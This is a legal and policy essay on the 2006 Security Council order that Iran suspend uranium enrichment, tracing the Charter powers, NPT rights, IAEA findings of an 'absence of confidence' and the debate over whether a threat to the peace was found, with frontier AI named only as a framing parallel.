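# Security Council action on lost confidence: Iran's enrichment suspension and the case for halting frontier AI

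## The Charter powers and nuclear inspections behind the Iran case

On 31 July 2006 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel and, carried further, into the explosive material of a bomb. The order is Resolution 1696. It passed by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), the organisation's press record of the meeting, reproduces the text: Iran had a month to halt "all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development". (Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium, the other bomb material, from spent reactor fuel.)

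No treaty forbade enrichment, and nobody had proved that Iran was building a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, had established that Iran hid facilities and failed to report nuclear material over many years, but they had not found a weapons programme. Joyner, who then taught law at the University of Warwick, wrote in his early 2006 essay *The Iran Nuclear Standoff* that they had "no conclusive evidence" of one. The US ambassador, John Bolton, told the Council that Iran was pursuing nuclear weapons, but the resolution contains no such finding. The members wrote in the preamble that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

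The dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the work of training them, are also hard to prove or rule out. In Iran's case, the Council's authority to act came from the UN Charter.

### The Council's powers in the order of their use

The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council fifteen members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent members. The Charter still lists the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia now holds. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

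The Security Council's authority comes from Article 24 of the UN Charter, in which the UN's members give it "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council must follow the Charter's purposes and principles. The first purpose, in Article 1, includes collective measures for the "prevention and removal" of threats to the peace, so the mandate covers harm that has not happened yet. One of the principles, Article 2(7), keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which on its face would include a government's own fuel plant. However, the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which contains the Council's compulsory powers.

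Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and then either makes recommendations or decides on measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Article 39 sets no standard of proof and provides for no review of the finding, so the judgement is left to the Council's fifteen member governments.

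Article 40 lets the Council call on the parties to take provisional measures before it recommends or decides anything further. These are interim steps that keep a situation from getting worse without affecting anyone's rights or claims. The Council cited this article against Iran. About five months earlier, Joyner had described the likely path as going straight from Article 39 to sanctions, without mentioning Article 40.

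Sanctions come under Article 41, which covers measures short of force. Its examples include fully or partly cutting economic relations and transport, postal and radio links, and severing diplomatic relations. These measures depend on other UN members, which have to stop trading with the target or close their ports to it. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers that Article 41 measures would be inadequate or have proved so. In Resolution 1696, the Council warned Iran of Article 41 measures but did not mention Article 42.

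Under Article 25, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, which makes them binding. China's delegate cited the article just after the vote on Iran. In *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Reed (2006) adds Article 103, which gives a member's Charter obligations priority over its obligations under any other treaty. In her view, Iran's treaty arguments stopped mattering on 31 July, whatever their merit before then. This holds only if the order itself was lawful, because Article 25 ends with the proviso "in accordance with the present Charter". Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, told the Council that its involvement had no legal basis because a peaceful programme threatened nobody.

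The veto comes from Article 27, which requires nine votes for any decision and, on all but procedural questions, requires those nine to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Persbo (2005), then a researcher at the London verification institute VERTIC, notes in *Raising the stakes* that abstaining counts as concurring, so a permanent member has to vote no to block a text. Resolution 1696 passed by 14 votes to 1 over the opposition of Qatar, an elected member, but it would have failed if Russia had cast the only no vote.

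A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement. The Charter imposes no such duty under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto compulsory measures aimed at itself. Iran had no veto, but China and Russia did, and they supported Tehran. For that reason, Persbo doubted in September 2005 that the Council would take firm action, and thought the issue might not even get the nine votes it needed to reach the agenda. But both countries voted for Council action ten months later.

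### Enrichment as a route to fuel and to weapons

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. Only 0.72 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need a higher share, which enrichment provides. According to an IAEA explainer, the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20 per cent uranium-235, and most commercial reactors use fuel below 5 per cent.

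Iran chose gas centrifuges to enrich its uranium. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, explains that a centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, at high speed to raise the concentration of uranium-235. One pass raises it only slightly, so operators link many machines and feed the enriched gas from each stage into the next. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium past reactor grade to the roughly 90 per cent that the Congressional Research Service gives as typical for weapons.

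Most of the work of enriching uranium also comes early. Natural uranium has about 138 other atoms, nearly all of them uranium-238, for each atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent has 19, and 20 per cent material has four. At 90 per cent, there is one other atom for every nine of uranium-235. A plant making reactor fuel has therefore removed about 119 of the original 138, ignoring the uranium-235 lost in the waste. Counting atoms is cruder than the measure of effort engineers use, but it gives a similar result. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed for weapons-grade material.

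A stock of reactor fuel shortens the time a country needs to produce enough material for one weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, that time depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the amount and concentration of the uranium it feeds in. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A government with a working centrifuge plant has the means to complete that step, though it still has to design and build the device.

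Inspectors can monitor a declared plant, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the tools as limits on the number and type of centrifuges and monitors that send enrichment levels straight to the IAEA. These tools don't help with a plant that inspectors don't know about, and they don't stop a state from learning how to enrich uranium. Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, raised the problem of learning in the Council in July 2006, when he objected that continued enrichment work, including research, would let Iran develop the know-how to produce fissile material. A state can use experience from a small, fully monitored set of centrifuges to run a hidden one.

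Persbo compared the capacity of Iran's plants with the needs of its planned power programme to judge what the plants were for. The conversion plant at Esfahan, which makes the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges need, had a design capacity of 200 tonnes a year. The 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power that Iran planned would have needed about 1,800 tonnes. Persbo judged the fuel cycle too small for the power programme and "very suitable" for a weapons programme. The mismatch is a reason for suspicion, but a weak one, because Iran could have meant to expand later, as Persbo acknowledged.

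Iran's centrifuge facilities have been the main concern since August 2002, when an exile group disclosed sites that Tehran had kept secret from the IAEA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Plutonium was a lesser concern. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* says that the IAEA was still investigating past experiments in separating plutonium, but that Iran had no known plant for doing so.

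### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iran's own commitments on nuclear work are in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), as published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Article II forbids a state without nuclear weapons to receive them from anyone, to make or otherwise acquire them, or to seek or accept help in making them. Article III requires such a state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA accepting safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the Agency uses to check that nobody diverts this material to weapons. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "in conformity with Articles I and II" (Article I forbids nuclear-armed states to pass weapons on). The treaty does not use the word "enrichment".

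Iran built its case on Article IV of the NPT. Its wording helped Iran because the article makes the right to nuclear energy conditional on conforming to Articles I and II, but not Article III. Persbo concluded in 2005 that Iran still had this right, because its safeguards failures had broken Article III but the evidence had not shown a breach of Article II. He wrote that a state in extensive breach of its safeguards should arguably at least have its right to continue suspended, and called it "most unfortunate" that the NPT has no such rule.

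A state can rely on Article IV only if its nuclear work is "for peaceful purposes". Other states use safeguards to check that purpose, so a government that has evaded safeguards for years is asking them to trust that it meets the condition. But the treaty does not oblige a state to stop that work because others doubt its purpose.

Article X of the NPT added to the unease because it lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Persbo reports that several observers feared Iran would build up the capacity legally, withdraw, and then be free under the treaty to make weapons. According to Joyner, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad reportedly said in February 2006 that Iran would reconsider its commitment to the NPT if others pursued compulsory measures.

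### The IAEA Board

The Board of Governors runs the IAEA between meetings of the General Conference, where every member country has a seat. Under the IAEA Statute of 1956, the outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in atomic technology, plus the leading country of any region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects twenty-two more, taking regional balance into account. In 2005 the Board had 35 members. Each has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides nearly everything except the budget. No member has a veto, so the others can outvote any of the Security Council's five permanent members.

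Persbo predicted a fragmented Board, with fourteen votes held by the developing countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, fourteen by the Western group, five uncommitted, and China and Russia inclined towards Iran. The Board was less divided than he predicted when it voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Council. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists 27 governments in favour, including China, Russia, India, Brazil and Egypt, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against.

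Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. A separate clause requires the Agency to notify the Council whenever its work raises questions within the Council's competence, with or without a breach. The Board invoked both clauses in September 2005, as *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (Iran Watch, 2006) recounts, but then put off making the report.

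If the state still does not comply, the Board can impose only mild penalties of its own. It can cut off assistance that the Agency or its members provide and ask for the return of material and equipment. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership privileges, which requires persistent violation and a two-thirds vote. These penalties suit a country that depends on outside help, but Esfahan was receiving little that could be withdrawn. China had backed out of the project in 1996, and Iran, by Persbo's account, built the plant with its own resources.

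The IAEA Board cannot order a country to shut down its own centrifuges. Reed, who is critical of Iran's position, concedes that Tehran was legally correct on this point, since neither the NPT nor the Agency's Statute gives the IAEA a right to require a suspension. For three years the Board could only ask Iran to suspend enrichment. The Security Council then acted "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA", although "required" is a stronger word than the Statute supports.

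### From disclosure to order, 2002–2006

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian exile group discloses undeclared nuclear sites; opposition groups' revelations that year include Natanz and Arak | Congressional Research Service; Joyner |
| Late 2003 to August 2005 | Iran suspends enrichment voluntarily, with interruptions, then restarts uranium conversion at Esfahan | Reed; Persbo |
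| 26 November 2003 | The IAEA Board concludes that Iran failed "in a number of instances" to meet its safeguards obligations | Joyner |
| 18 December 2003 | Iran signs the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that allows wider inspections | Persbo |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance and defers its report to the Council | Iran Watch |
| January 2006 | Iran takes steps to resume centrifuge research | Arms Control Association |
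| 4 February 2006 | The Board votes 27–3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council | Iran Watch |
| 29 March 2006 | The Council's president issues a statement repeating the Board's demands | United Nations |
| 6 June 2006 | Six governments offer Iran a package of incentives | United Nations |
| 31 July 2006 | The Council adopts Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1 | United Nations |

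## What the IAEA meant by an absence of confidence

In resolution GOV/2005/77, adopted on 24 September 2005, the IAEA Board of Governors wrote of a "resulting absence of confidence that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively for peaceful purposes" (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2005). The Board did not say that the programme was military. What the phrase does claim depends on what inspectors can conclude about a country.

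### What inspectors can conclude

A state breaches its reporting duties when it fails to tell the IAEA about nuclear material or facilities that its safeguards agreement covers, whatever its motive. Inspectors establish a breach by comparing the state's declarations with what they find. *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006) forwarded the IAEA's file on Iran to the Security Council, and a September 2005 report in that file lists Iran's breaches. Iran had not reported importing natural uranium in 1991, testing centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran in 1999 and 2002, or separating plutonium from uranium it had irradiated in a research reactor. It also had not declared the enrichment facility at the workshop or its laser enrichment plants at two other sites.

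Inspectors check that nobody has diverted declared material by comparing a state's records with measurements. From August 2004 Iran fed about 37 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate into the conversion plant at Esfahan. In April 2005 inspectors measured what the plant held, including scrap and waste. The difference between the two amounts was under 1 per cent, which is acceptable for a plant of that size. This result covers only uranium that Iran had declared to the Agency.

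Inspectors find it much harder to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. They have no inventory to check against, and the most important places are the ones nobody has shown them. They have to reconstruct the programme's history, including dates, suppliers and quantities, and look for gaps that could hide something undeclared.

The Additional Protocol's wider inspections and fuller declarations help the IAEA check for undeclared activities. Iran had not ratified the protocol but applied it voluntarily from late 2003. In May 2004 it declared its uranium mines and mills, and inspectors visited three of those sites between July and October. IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Board that ruling out undeclared activities normally takes a long time, even with the protocol in force. Iran's past concealment meant it would take longer there.

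Neither agreement gives the IAEA a general power to look for weapons work. ElBaradei reported that the agency's legal authority to pursue such work was limited unless there was some link to nuclear material. Engineers can test high explosives or redesign the nose of a missile without using any nuclear material. ElBaradei therefore asked Iran for "transparency measures" that went beyond both agreements: interviews and access to procurement records, equipment with both civilian and military uses, and certain military workshops.

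ElBaradei summarized the findings to date in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), his report of 27 February. Iran had committed many breaches and had been correcting them since October 2003. Inspectors had accounted for all the declared material but could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. ElBaradei's wording on diversion had also become more cautious. In September 2005 he wrote that the declared material was accounted for and "therefore" not diverted, but now he wrote that the Agency had not seen any diversion.

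### Two findings in GOV/2005/77

In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the Board found that Iran's breaches, detailed in an IAEA report of November 2003, constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute. Anna Langenbach, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that earlier resolutions had recorded the breaches without using that term. The only new failure inspectors reported in 2005 was Iran's late notice of some underground excavation at Esfahan. The Board acted after Iran restarted conversion there in August and its talks with Britain, France and Germany broke down.

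In paragraph 2 the Board listed four things that had raised "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council": Iran's history of concealment, the nature of its nuclear activities, the issues that had come to light during verification since September 2002, and the resulting absence of confidence. The quoted phrase comes from Article III.B.4, the notification clause of the IAEA Statute.

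A question is enough to trigger Article III.B.4, so the Agency does not need a finding about weapons. Governments can reasonably ask whether a hidden enrichment programme endangers international peace before they know what the programme is for. A stricter rule would also have been nearly useless, because the Agency would have had to prove weapons work, which it had only limited authority to investigate, before it could notify the Council.

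Article XII.C does not require a weapons finding either, but it does require a breach. Iran could answer that it had since filed the missing inventory reports, declared the workshop and the laser plants, and presented the available material to inspectors. The Board acknowledged "good progress" in the preamble. But these corrections could not explain why the original declarations were false, and the Board also wrote that it was uncertain of Iran's motives for concealing the work until October 2003.

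The resolution passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa were among those abstaining. The Board almost always acts by consensus, and by Langenbach's count it had held a vote only twice in two decades. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) said the split was a sign that there was no international consensus.

An early draft would have sent the case to the Council at once, but the sponsors dropped that to satisfy governments that wanted more time for diplomacy. In paragraph 3 the Board instead postponed both the report under Article XII.C and the notification under Article III.B.4, without setting a date for either. This fits poorly with the Statute, which uses "shall" in both places. The Board called the report and the notification "required" in the same sentence in which it postponed them. It evidently thought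 it could choose when to carry out the duty, and it chose on diplomatic grounds, which gives some support to Iran's complaint that the process was political.

### The questions still open in early 2006

Inspectors had swabbed places where Iran made, used or stored centrifuge parts and found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in its declared stock. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported parts, and that its own centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent. If this was untrue, Iran might have enriched more uranium than it admitted, or obtained enriched uranium from abroad. During 2005 the IAEA tested centrifuge parts from another country, and then a centrifuge that Iran's supply network had delivered elsewhere. The results tended to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles, but did not explain the rest or the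 low-enriched ones. Inspectors can tell from particles that enriched uranium, or something carrying traces of it, was once in a room, but not what anyone wanted it for.

The history of Iran's centrifuges had larger gaps. Iran had used a clandestine network to buy the technology for a design called the P-1 and later for the more advanced P-2. It showed inspectors a single handwritten page about an offer made in 1987 and said no other record existed. The offer covered a dismantled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran also could not produce any paperwork on the meetings that led to its purchase of 500 sets of P-1 parts in the mid-1990s.

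Iran also said that it received P-2 drawings around 1995 and did nothing with them until 2002. Inspectors found this hard to accept because the contractor who supposedly first saw the drawings in early 2002 had modified the design within a short time. The inspectors also asked about a mid-2003 inquiry for 900 magnets suited to the P-2, and Iran replied that it had never ordered or received them. A hidden P-2 programme would have meant that Iran knew more about enrichment than it admitted and might have a second plant. But P-2 machines can also make reactor fuel, so such a programme would not have established what the enrichment was for.

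One document from the network related directly to weapons. Its 15 pages described how to turn uranium hexafluoride into metal and cast enriched uranium into hemispheres, a step in making parts for a bomb. It gave no dimensions for finished parts. Iran said the suppliers had included it unasked. Iran let inspectors read the document and put it under seal, but refused them a copy. ElBaradei reported no sign that anyone had used it, and Iran's own experiments with uranium metal in the 1990s did not appear to have followed its procedures. The IAEA had seen the same document in another country, which fits Iran's account of a supplier handing out a standard package. Still, Iran had kept the instructions for years, and the 1987 offer had included casting equipment, which Iran said it never took up.

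Iran first said that its plutonium separation work ended in 1993, then acknowledged purifying plutonium solutions in 1995 and 1998. Eight sample discs contained much less plutonium-240 than the solution that Iran named as their source. This suggests that Iran's account of the experiments was wrong or incomplete. The experiments were small, and Iran had processed about 3 kilograms of irradiated uranium oxide in them.

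Inspectors also wanted to know what connection the armed forces had to the programme. The Physics Research Centre, which Iran said was set up in 1989 to advise the defence ministry, had tried to buy equipment that could be used for enrichment. Iran said the equipment was for a technical university where the centre's head also taught. In January 2006 it declined to let inspectors interview him, but it agreed a month later. Inspectors could not examine the centre's buildings at Lavisan-Shian because the city of Tehran had razed the site, starting in December 2003. Iran attributed the demolition to a property dispute between the city and the ministry, and the IAEA found the documents consistent with that explanation.

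The most serious allegations came from information that others had given the IAEA. It described a project to convert uranium dioxide into "green salt" (uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate on the way to hexafluoride or metal), tests of high explosives, and the design of a missile re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. The three activities appeared to have administrative links. If genuine, the information was evidence of weapons intent, which centrifuge parts alone could not provide. Iran called the documents fabricated, agreed to discuss green salt and declined to discuss the rest. Inspectors had not finished assessing the information, and even authentic design studies would not have shown that Iran had built a weapon or decided to. In November 2005, inspectors had visited buildings at Parchin, a military site, where they saw no unusual activity and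 their samples showed no nuclear material.

### The report to the Council

Iran's decision to resume centrifuge research in January 2006 brought the Board back into session on 2 February. Two days later it adopted GOV/2006/14. The Board said that Iran could best resolve the questions and build confidence by responding to its earlier calls, and "deemed it necessary" for Iran to:

- suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development, and let the IAEA verify the halt;
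- reconsider building a research reactor moderated by heavy water, a type well suited to producing plutonium;
- ratify the Additional Protocol promptly and implement it in full;
- continue to act in accordance with the protocol until then;
- provide the interviews, documents and access to sites that ElBaradei had asked for.

The Board had urged much the same five steps in September. The main change was the mention of research and development, which Iran had just announced it would resume.

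Russia, China and Brazil, which had abstained in September, were now part of the 27–3 majority for reporting Iran. Iran Watch lists Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa as the five abstentions. ElBaradei wrote to the Council the same day, listing the IAEA's reports and resolutions and saying that the Board had asked him to send them. He cited neither Article XII.C nor Article III.B.4 and drew no conclusion about weapons.

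On 6 February Iran responded to the Board's report by telling the IAEA that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol and asking it to remove the monitoring equipment that went beyond Iran's basic safeguards agreement. The Board had reported Iran partly because inspectors could not rule out undeclared activities, and the inspectors now lost the access best suited to ruling them out. On 11 February Iran fed uranium hexafluoride into a single centrifuge at its pilot plant at Natanz. The plant remained under IAEA surveillance, but inspectors could no longer effectively monitor centrifuge research anywhere else.

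### Iran's objection and the record of concealment

Iran had already put its case against the September resolution in writing, in a reply the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/661 (published in French as *Communication datée du 4 novembre 2005 reçue de la mission permanente*, 2005). Iran argued that more than 1,400 days of inspection had found no diversion, so there was no security concern to place before the Council and paragraph 2 had no legal basis. It described the breaches as differences over how to interpret the safeguards rules, and said it had corrected them anyway. It also pointed out that the IAEA had only ever given a handful of countries its assurance that they had no undeclared activities, and argued that the Board was faulting Iran alone for something that was true of most members.

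A broader objection behind these points is that no safeguards agreement obliges a state to inspire confidence. A state can satisfy a duty to report uranium by reporting it, but nothing it does can prove that there is no centrifuge anywhere on its territory. Coffey (2016), in *Let's Get Into the Legalities*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, similarly argues that states such as Iran consented to a defined inspection mandate, and that the IAEA expanded it.

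Most countries lacked the broader assurance, as Iran said, but the Board did not report them to the Council. Iran's case differed because of its conduct toward inspectors, which comes first in the Board's list in paragraph 2. According to the file that Annan forwarded, Iran refused inspectors access to the Kalaye workshop in February 2003 and refused to let them take samples there in March. It moved equipment to another company's premises and renovated part of the workshop before inspectors could return to take samples in August.

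Iran's account of its programme also changed. Iran first said it began centrifuge work in 1997, using published information and computer models. The IAEA's experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way. In August Iran moved the starting date back to 1985 and acknowledged receiving drawings through an intermediary around 1987. It had also told inspectors that it had never tested centrifuges with nuclear material, but in October it admitted testing them with 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. It had earlier blamed the disappearance of that material on leaking valves.

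This history weakens the complaint that Iran was being asked to prove a negative. Iran had rebuilt the rooms where inspectors might have found answers, and the IAEA reported that the renovation had interfered with its work. Much of what inspectors were asking for was specific: a copy of the 15-page document, shipping records, an interview with a former official. They had also accepted less than certainty about Iran's conversion experiments of the 1980s and early 1990s. They acknowledged that they could no longer verify the details, confirmed that the surviving equipment fitted the declared scale of the work, and moved the subject to routine inspection.

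In April 2006 Iran offered to resolve the remaining questions if its file stayed with the IAEA, and promised a timetable within three weeks. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2006), which contains ElBaradei's report of 31 August, records that no timetable had arrived. In August Iranian officials also made inspectors destroy their notes on the uranium-metal document. New test results showed highly enriched uranium particles on equipment at the technical university and at a waste store, so the contamination question had grown since February.

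The objection still has some force. Iran said it had no minutes or notebooks from the 1987 deal because the early programme was secret. If that was true, Iran could not produce them however willing it became. Yet the Board wanted inspectors to be able to reconstruct "all aspects" of Iran's past nuclear activities. Any state would find that standard difficult to meet after twenty years, and the Board did not say how much less it would accept.

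The absence of the word "confidence" from Iran's safeguards agreement matters less because Article III.B.4 only sets out when the IAEA should inform the Council, and does not punish breaches of the agreement. The Board therefore did not have to identify a duty to inspire confidence, only to judge that the Agency's work had raised questions of the kind the Council deals with. That was a reasonable judgement to make about a country that had hidden an enrichment programme for years.

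Iran had a stronger case against the steps themselves. It objected that nobody can compel a state to ratify a treaty, and that no questions about the conversion plant at Esfahan remained unresolved. Langenbach, who was not arguing Iran's case, also observed that the safeguards agreement did not require the steps the Board had urged in September. The Board itself had described the earlier suspension as voluntary and not legally binding.

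## Whether the Council found a threat to the peace in Iran

To make the IAEA Board's steps compulsory, the Council needed one of the grounds in Article 39. The only plausible ground was a threat to the peace, because the complaint against Iran concerned a nuclear programme, not an attack. Yet the word "threat" does not appear in Resolution 1696. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council found a threat implicitly, had already found one in earlier statements about weapons of mass destruction, or never found one.

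### The meaning of "threat to the peace"

Article 39 refers to "the existence of any threat to the peace". In *Collective Security*, Alexander Orakhelashvili takes "existence" to mean that the threat must be real and present, and that the Council must establish it from facts such as its scale and gravity. The structure of the Charter gives him some support. Chapter VI covers disputes that are "likely to endanger" peace, and under it the Council can generally only make recommendations. If a likely danger also counted as a threat under Article 39, the Council could bypass Chapter VI whenever it liked. But a threat always concerns future harm, and the Charter does not specify how close that harm must be.

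At first the Council's members distinguished strictly between potential and existing threats to the peace. In 1946 a sub-committee examined General Franco's government in Spain and concluded that it was a potential menace but not an existing threat, and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction to order enforcement measures. Wood and Sthoeger recount this in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of their book on the Council.

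The Council has since taken a much broader view. In another chapter, *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, Wood and Sthoeger argue that nothing in Article 39 limits a threat to one country or dispute. The Council can treat a worldwide problem such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat, and take measures against everyone or against a particular state. They also warn that states may stop complying if the Council uses its powers without good reason.

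The leading judicial statement on threats to the peace comes from the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, the first person it tried, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal, but the Appeals Chamber rejected this in 1995. The judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than aggression, which is easier to define in law, and accepted that the Council has very wide discretion in finding one. But they held that the finding must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. They did not need to say where that limit lies, because the war in Yugoslavia was clearly within it. *Tadić* therefore leaves the Council considerable room to call a secretive enrichment programme a threat. The judges did not decide whether the Council can use its powers without calling something a threat.

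Whether a resolution is binding is a separate question. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice advised that members' duty under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions is not limited to decisions made under Chapter VII. The Council had declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal without invoking that chapter. Whether a resolution contains a binding decision depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles it cites and any other relevant circumstances. According to Safia Southey's legal commentary *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the verb matters most: "decides" is binding, "calls upon" is a recommendation, and lawyers disagree about whether "demands" is binding.

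By the Court's test, the Council meant to bind Iran. It demanded the suspension, cited Article 40 and wrote that it was acting to make the suspension mandatory. But the Council could have intended to bind Iran and still lacked the power to do so.

Two of the judges who dissented in the Namibia case worried that the Council could easily stretch its power to act on threats to the peace. Gerald Fitzmaurice wrote that almost any bitter international controversy can be presented as a latent threat to peace, even when the danger is too remote to be a real one. André Gros objected that a distant effect on peace was not enough to turn the Council into a world government. Their concern applies to Iran because a finding in 2006 would have rested on what a fuel programme might later become.

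The Council's use of the word "threat" has also depended on who its members are willing to criticise. In March 2026 it voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to condemn Iran's strikes on Gulf states and Jordan as "a serious threat to international peace and security". Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli bombing campaign, which the resolution does not mention, as Verfassungsblog notes. A comment article in The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, concludes that the Council applies Article 39 according to the order of events and diplomatic alignments, not a fixed standard. The Council used the language of Article 39 in 2026 without citing any chapter of the Charter, whereas in 2006 it had cited Chapter VII but avoided that language.

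### The wording on Iran and North Korea

North Korea is a useful comparison because the Council dealt with both countries in the second half of 2006. The table shows what the Council wrote in five resolutions on Iran and two on North Korea.

| Resolution | Subject | Charter basis cited | Wording on a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1695 (July 2006) | North Korea's missile launches | No article or chapter | Reaffirms that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a threat; says the launches jeopardise peace in the region |
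| 1696 (July 2006) | Iran | Article 40 | "Concerned by the proliferation risks presented by the Iranian nuclear programme"; no mention of a threat |
| 1718 (October 2006) | North Korea's nuclear test | Chapter VII, with measures under Article 41 | Reaffirms the general statement, then determines that there is a clear threat to international peace and security |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Iran | Article 41 | "Proliferation risks", and Iran's failure to comply with Resolution 1696; no determination |
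| 1747 (March 2007) | Iran | Article 41 | As in Resolution 1737 |
| 1803 (March 2008) | Iran | Article 41 | As in Resolution 1737 |
| 1929 (June 2010) | Iran | Article 41 | As in Resolution 1737 |

The Council kept to the phrase "proliferation risks" for four years, while its demands on Iran grew and it added sanctions. It had standard wording for finding a threat to the peace, and used it for North Korea five days after that country's 2006 nuclear test.

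It was easier to find a threat to the peace in North Korea, which said it had exploded a nuclear weapon, than in Iran, where inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work and gaps in the record. A government could honestly have thought that North Korea was a threat and Iran only a risk.

Earlier drafts of Resolution 1696 used stronger language. The preamble had described the Council as "mindful" of the threat from Iran's programme, and the May draft had cited Article 39, but both references were gone by July. Russia reportedly wanted Article 39 removed to make it harder for anyone to use the resolution as a step towards war. John Burroughs, an American disarmament lawyer, compared the drafts at the time, and the discussion under Butt's *Reforming UN Security Council Nuclear Sanctions Practice*, a post on the blog Arms Control Law, reproduces part of his analysis.

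### A finding implied by Chapter VII

The argument for an implied finding is that the fourteen governments that voted for Resolution 1696 found a threat when they cited Article 40 of Chapter VII. As its title states, the chapter is about threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, so a government that votes to act under it presumably believes that at least one of them exists. The Charter does not prescribe any wording for a finding.

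Britain made the same argument in 1998 about Resolution 1160, which placed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Its delegate said that the Council, by acting under Chapter VII, considered the situation a threat to international peace. Butt, a nuclear physicist who opposed the Council's treatment of Iran, also thought that invoking the chapter implied that the Council had found a threat to the peace. Wood and Sthoeger say only that the argument is possible.

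They give two earlier cases that may support it. In 1965, during the war between India and Pakistan, the Council demanded a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops without making a finding under Article 39. In 1967 it demanded a ceasefire between Israel and its neighbours and called the fighting a "menacing situation". Armies were already fighting in both cases, so the danger to peace was obvious without a finding. The Council may also have been acting under Chapter VI, which requires no such finding. Neither explanation fits Resolution 1696, because the Council cited Chapter VII by name and governments in 2006 still disagreed about whether Iran was dangerous at all.

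The drafting history also counts against an implied finding. Tyler Cullis, a legal commentator who took part in the discussion under Butt's post, says that Russia and China threatened to veto Resolution 1160 if it contained an explicit finding on Kosovo. He argues that nobody can in good faith read into a resolution a finding that two permanent members refused to allow. The deletions from the Iran draft raise the same difficulty, particularly since the International Court of Justice treats the discussions behind a resolution as evidence of its meaning.

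But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Cullis concedes that the private consultations on Iran left no public record, and calls the account of Russian and Chinese resistance a widely shared belief. Even if the account is true, Russia may have agreed that the programme was a threat but not wanted to give the United States a sentence to quote. Butt thought it disingenuous of Russia and China to object to the wording and then vote to act under Chapter VII.

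More seriously, the argument is circular. Article 39 requires a finding so that the Council can use its strongest powers only in certain situations. If using those powers is enough to prove the finding, the requirement restricts nothing. The purposes and principles mentioned in *Tadić* would still apply, but a critic would have no stated finding to measure against them.

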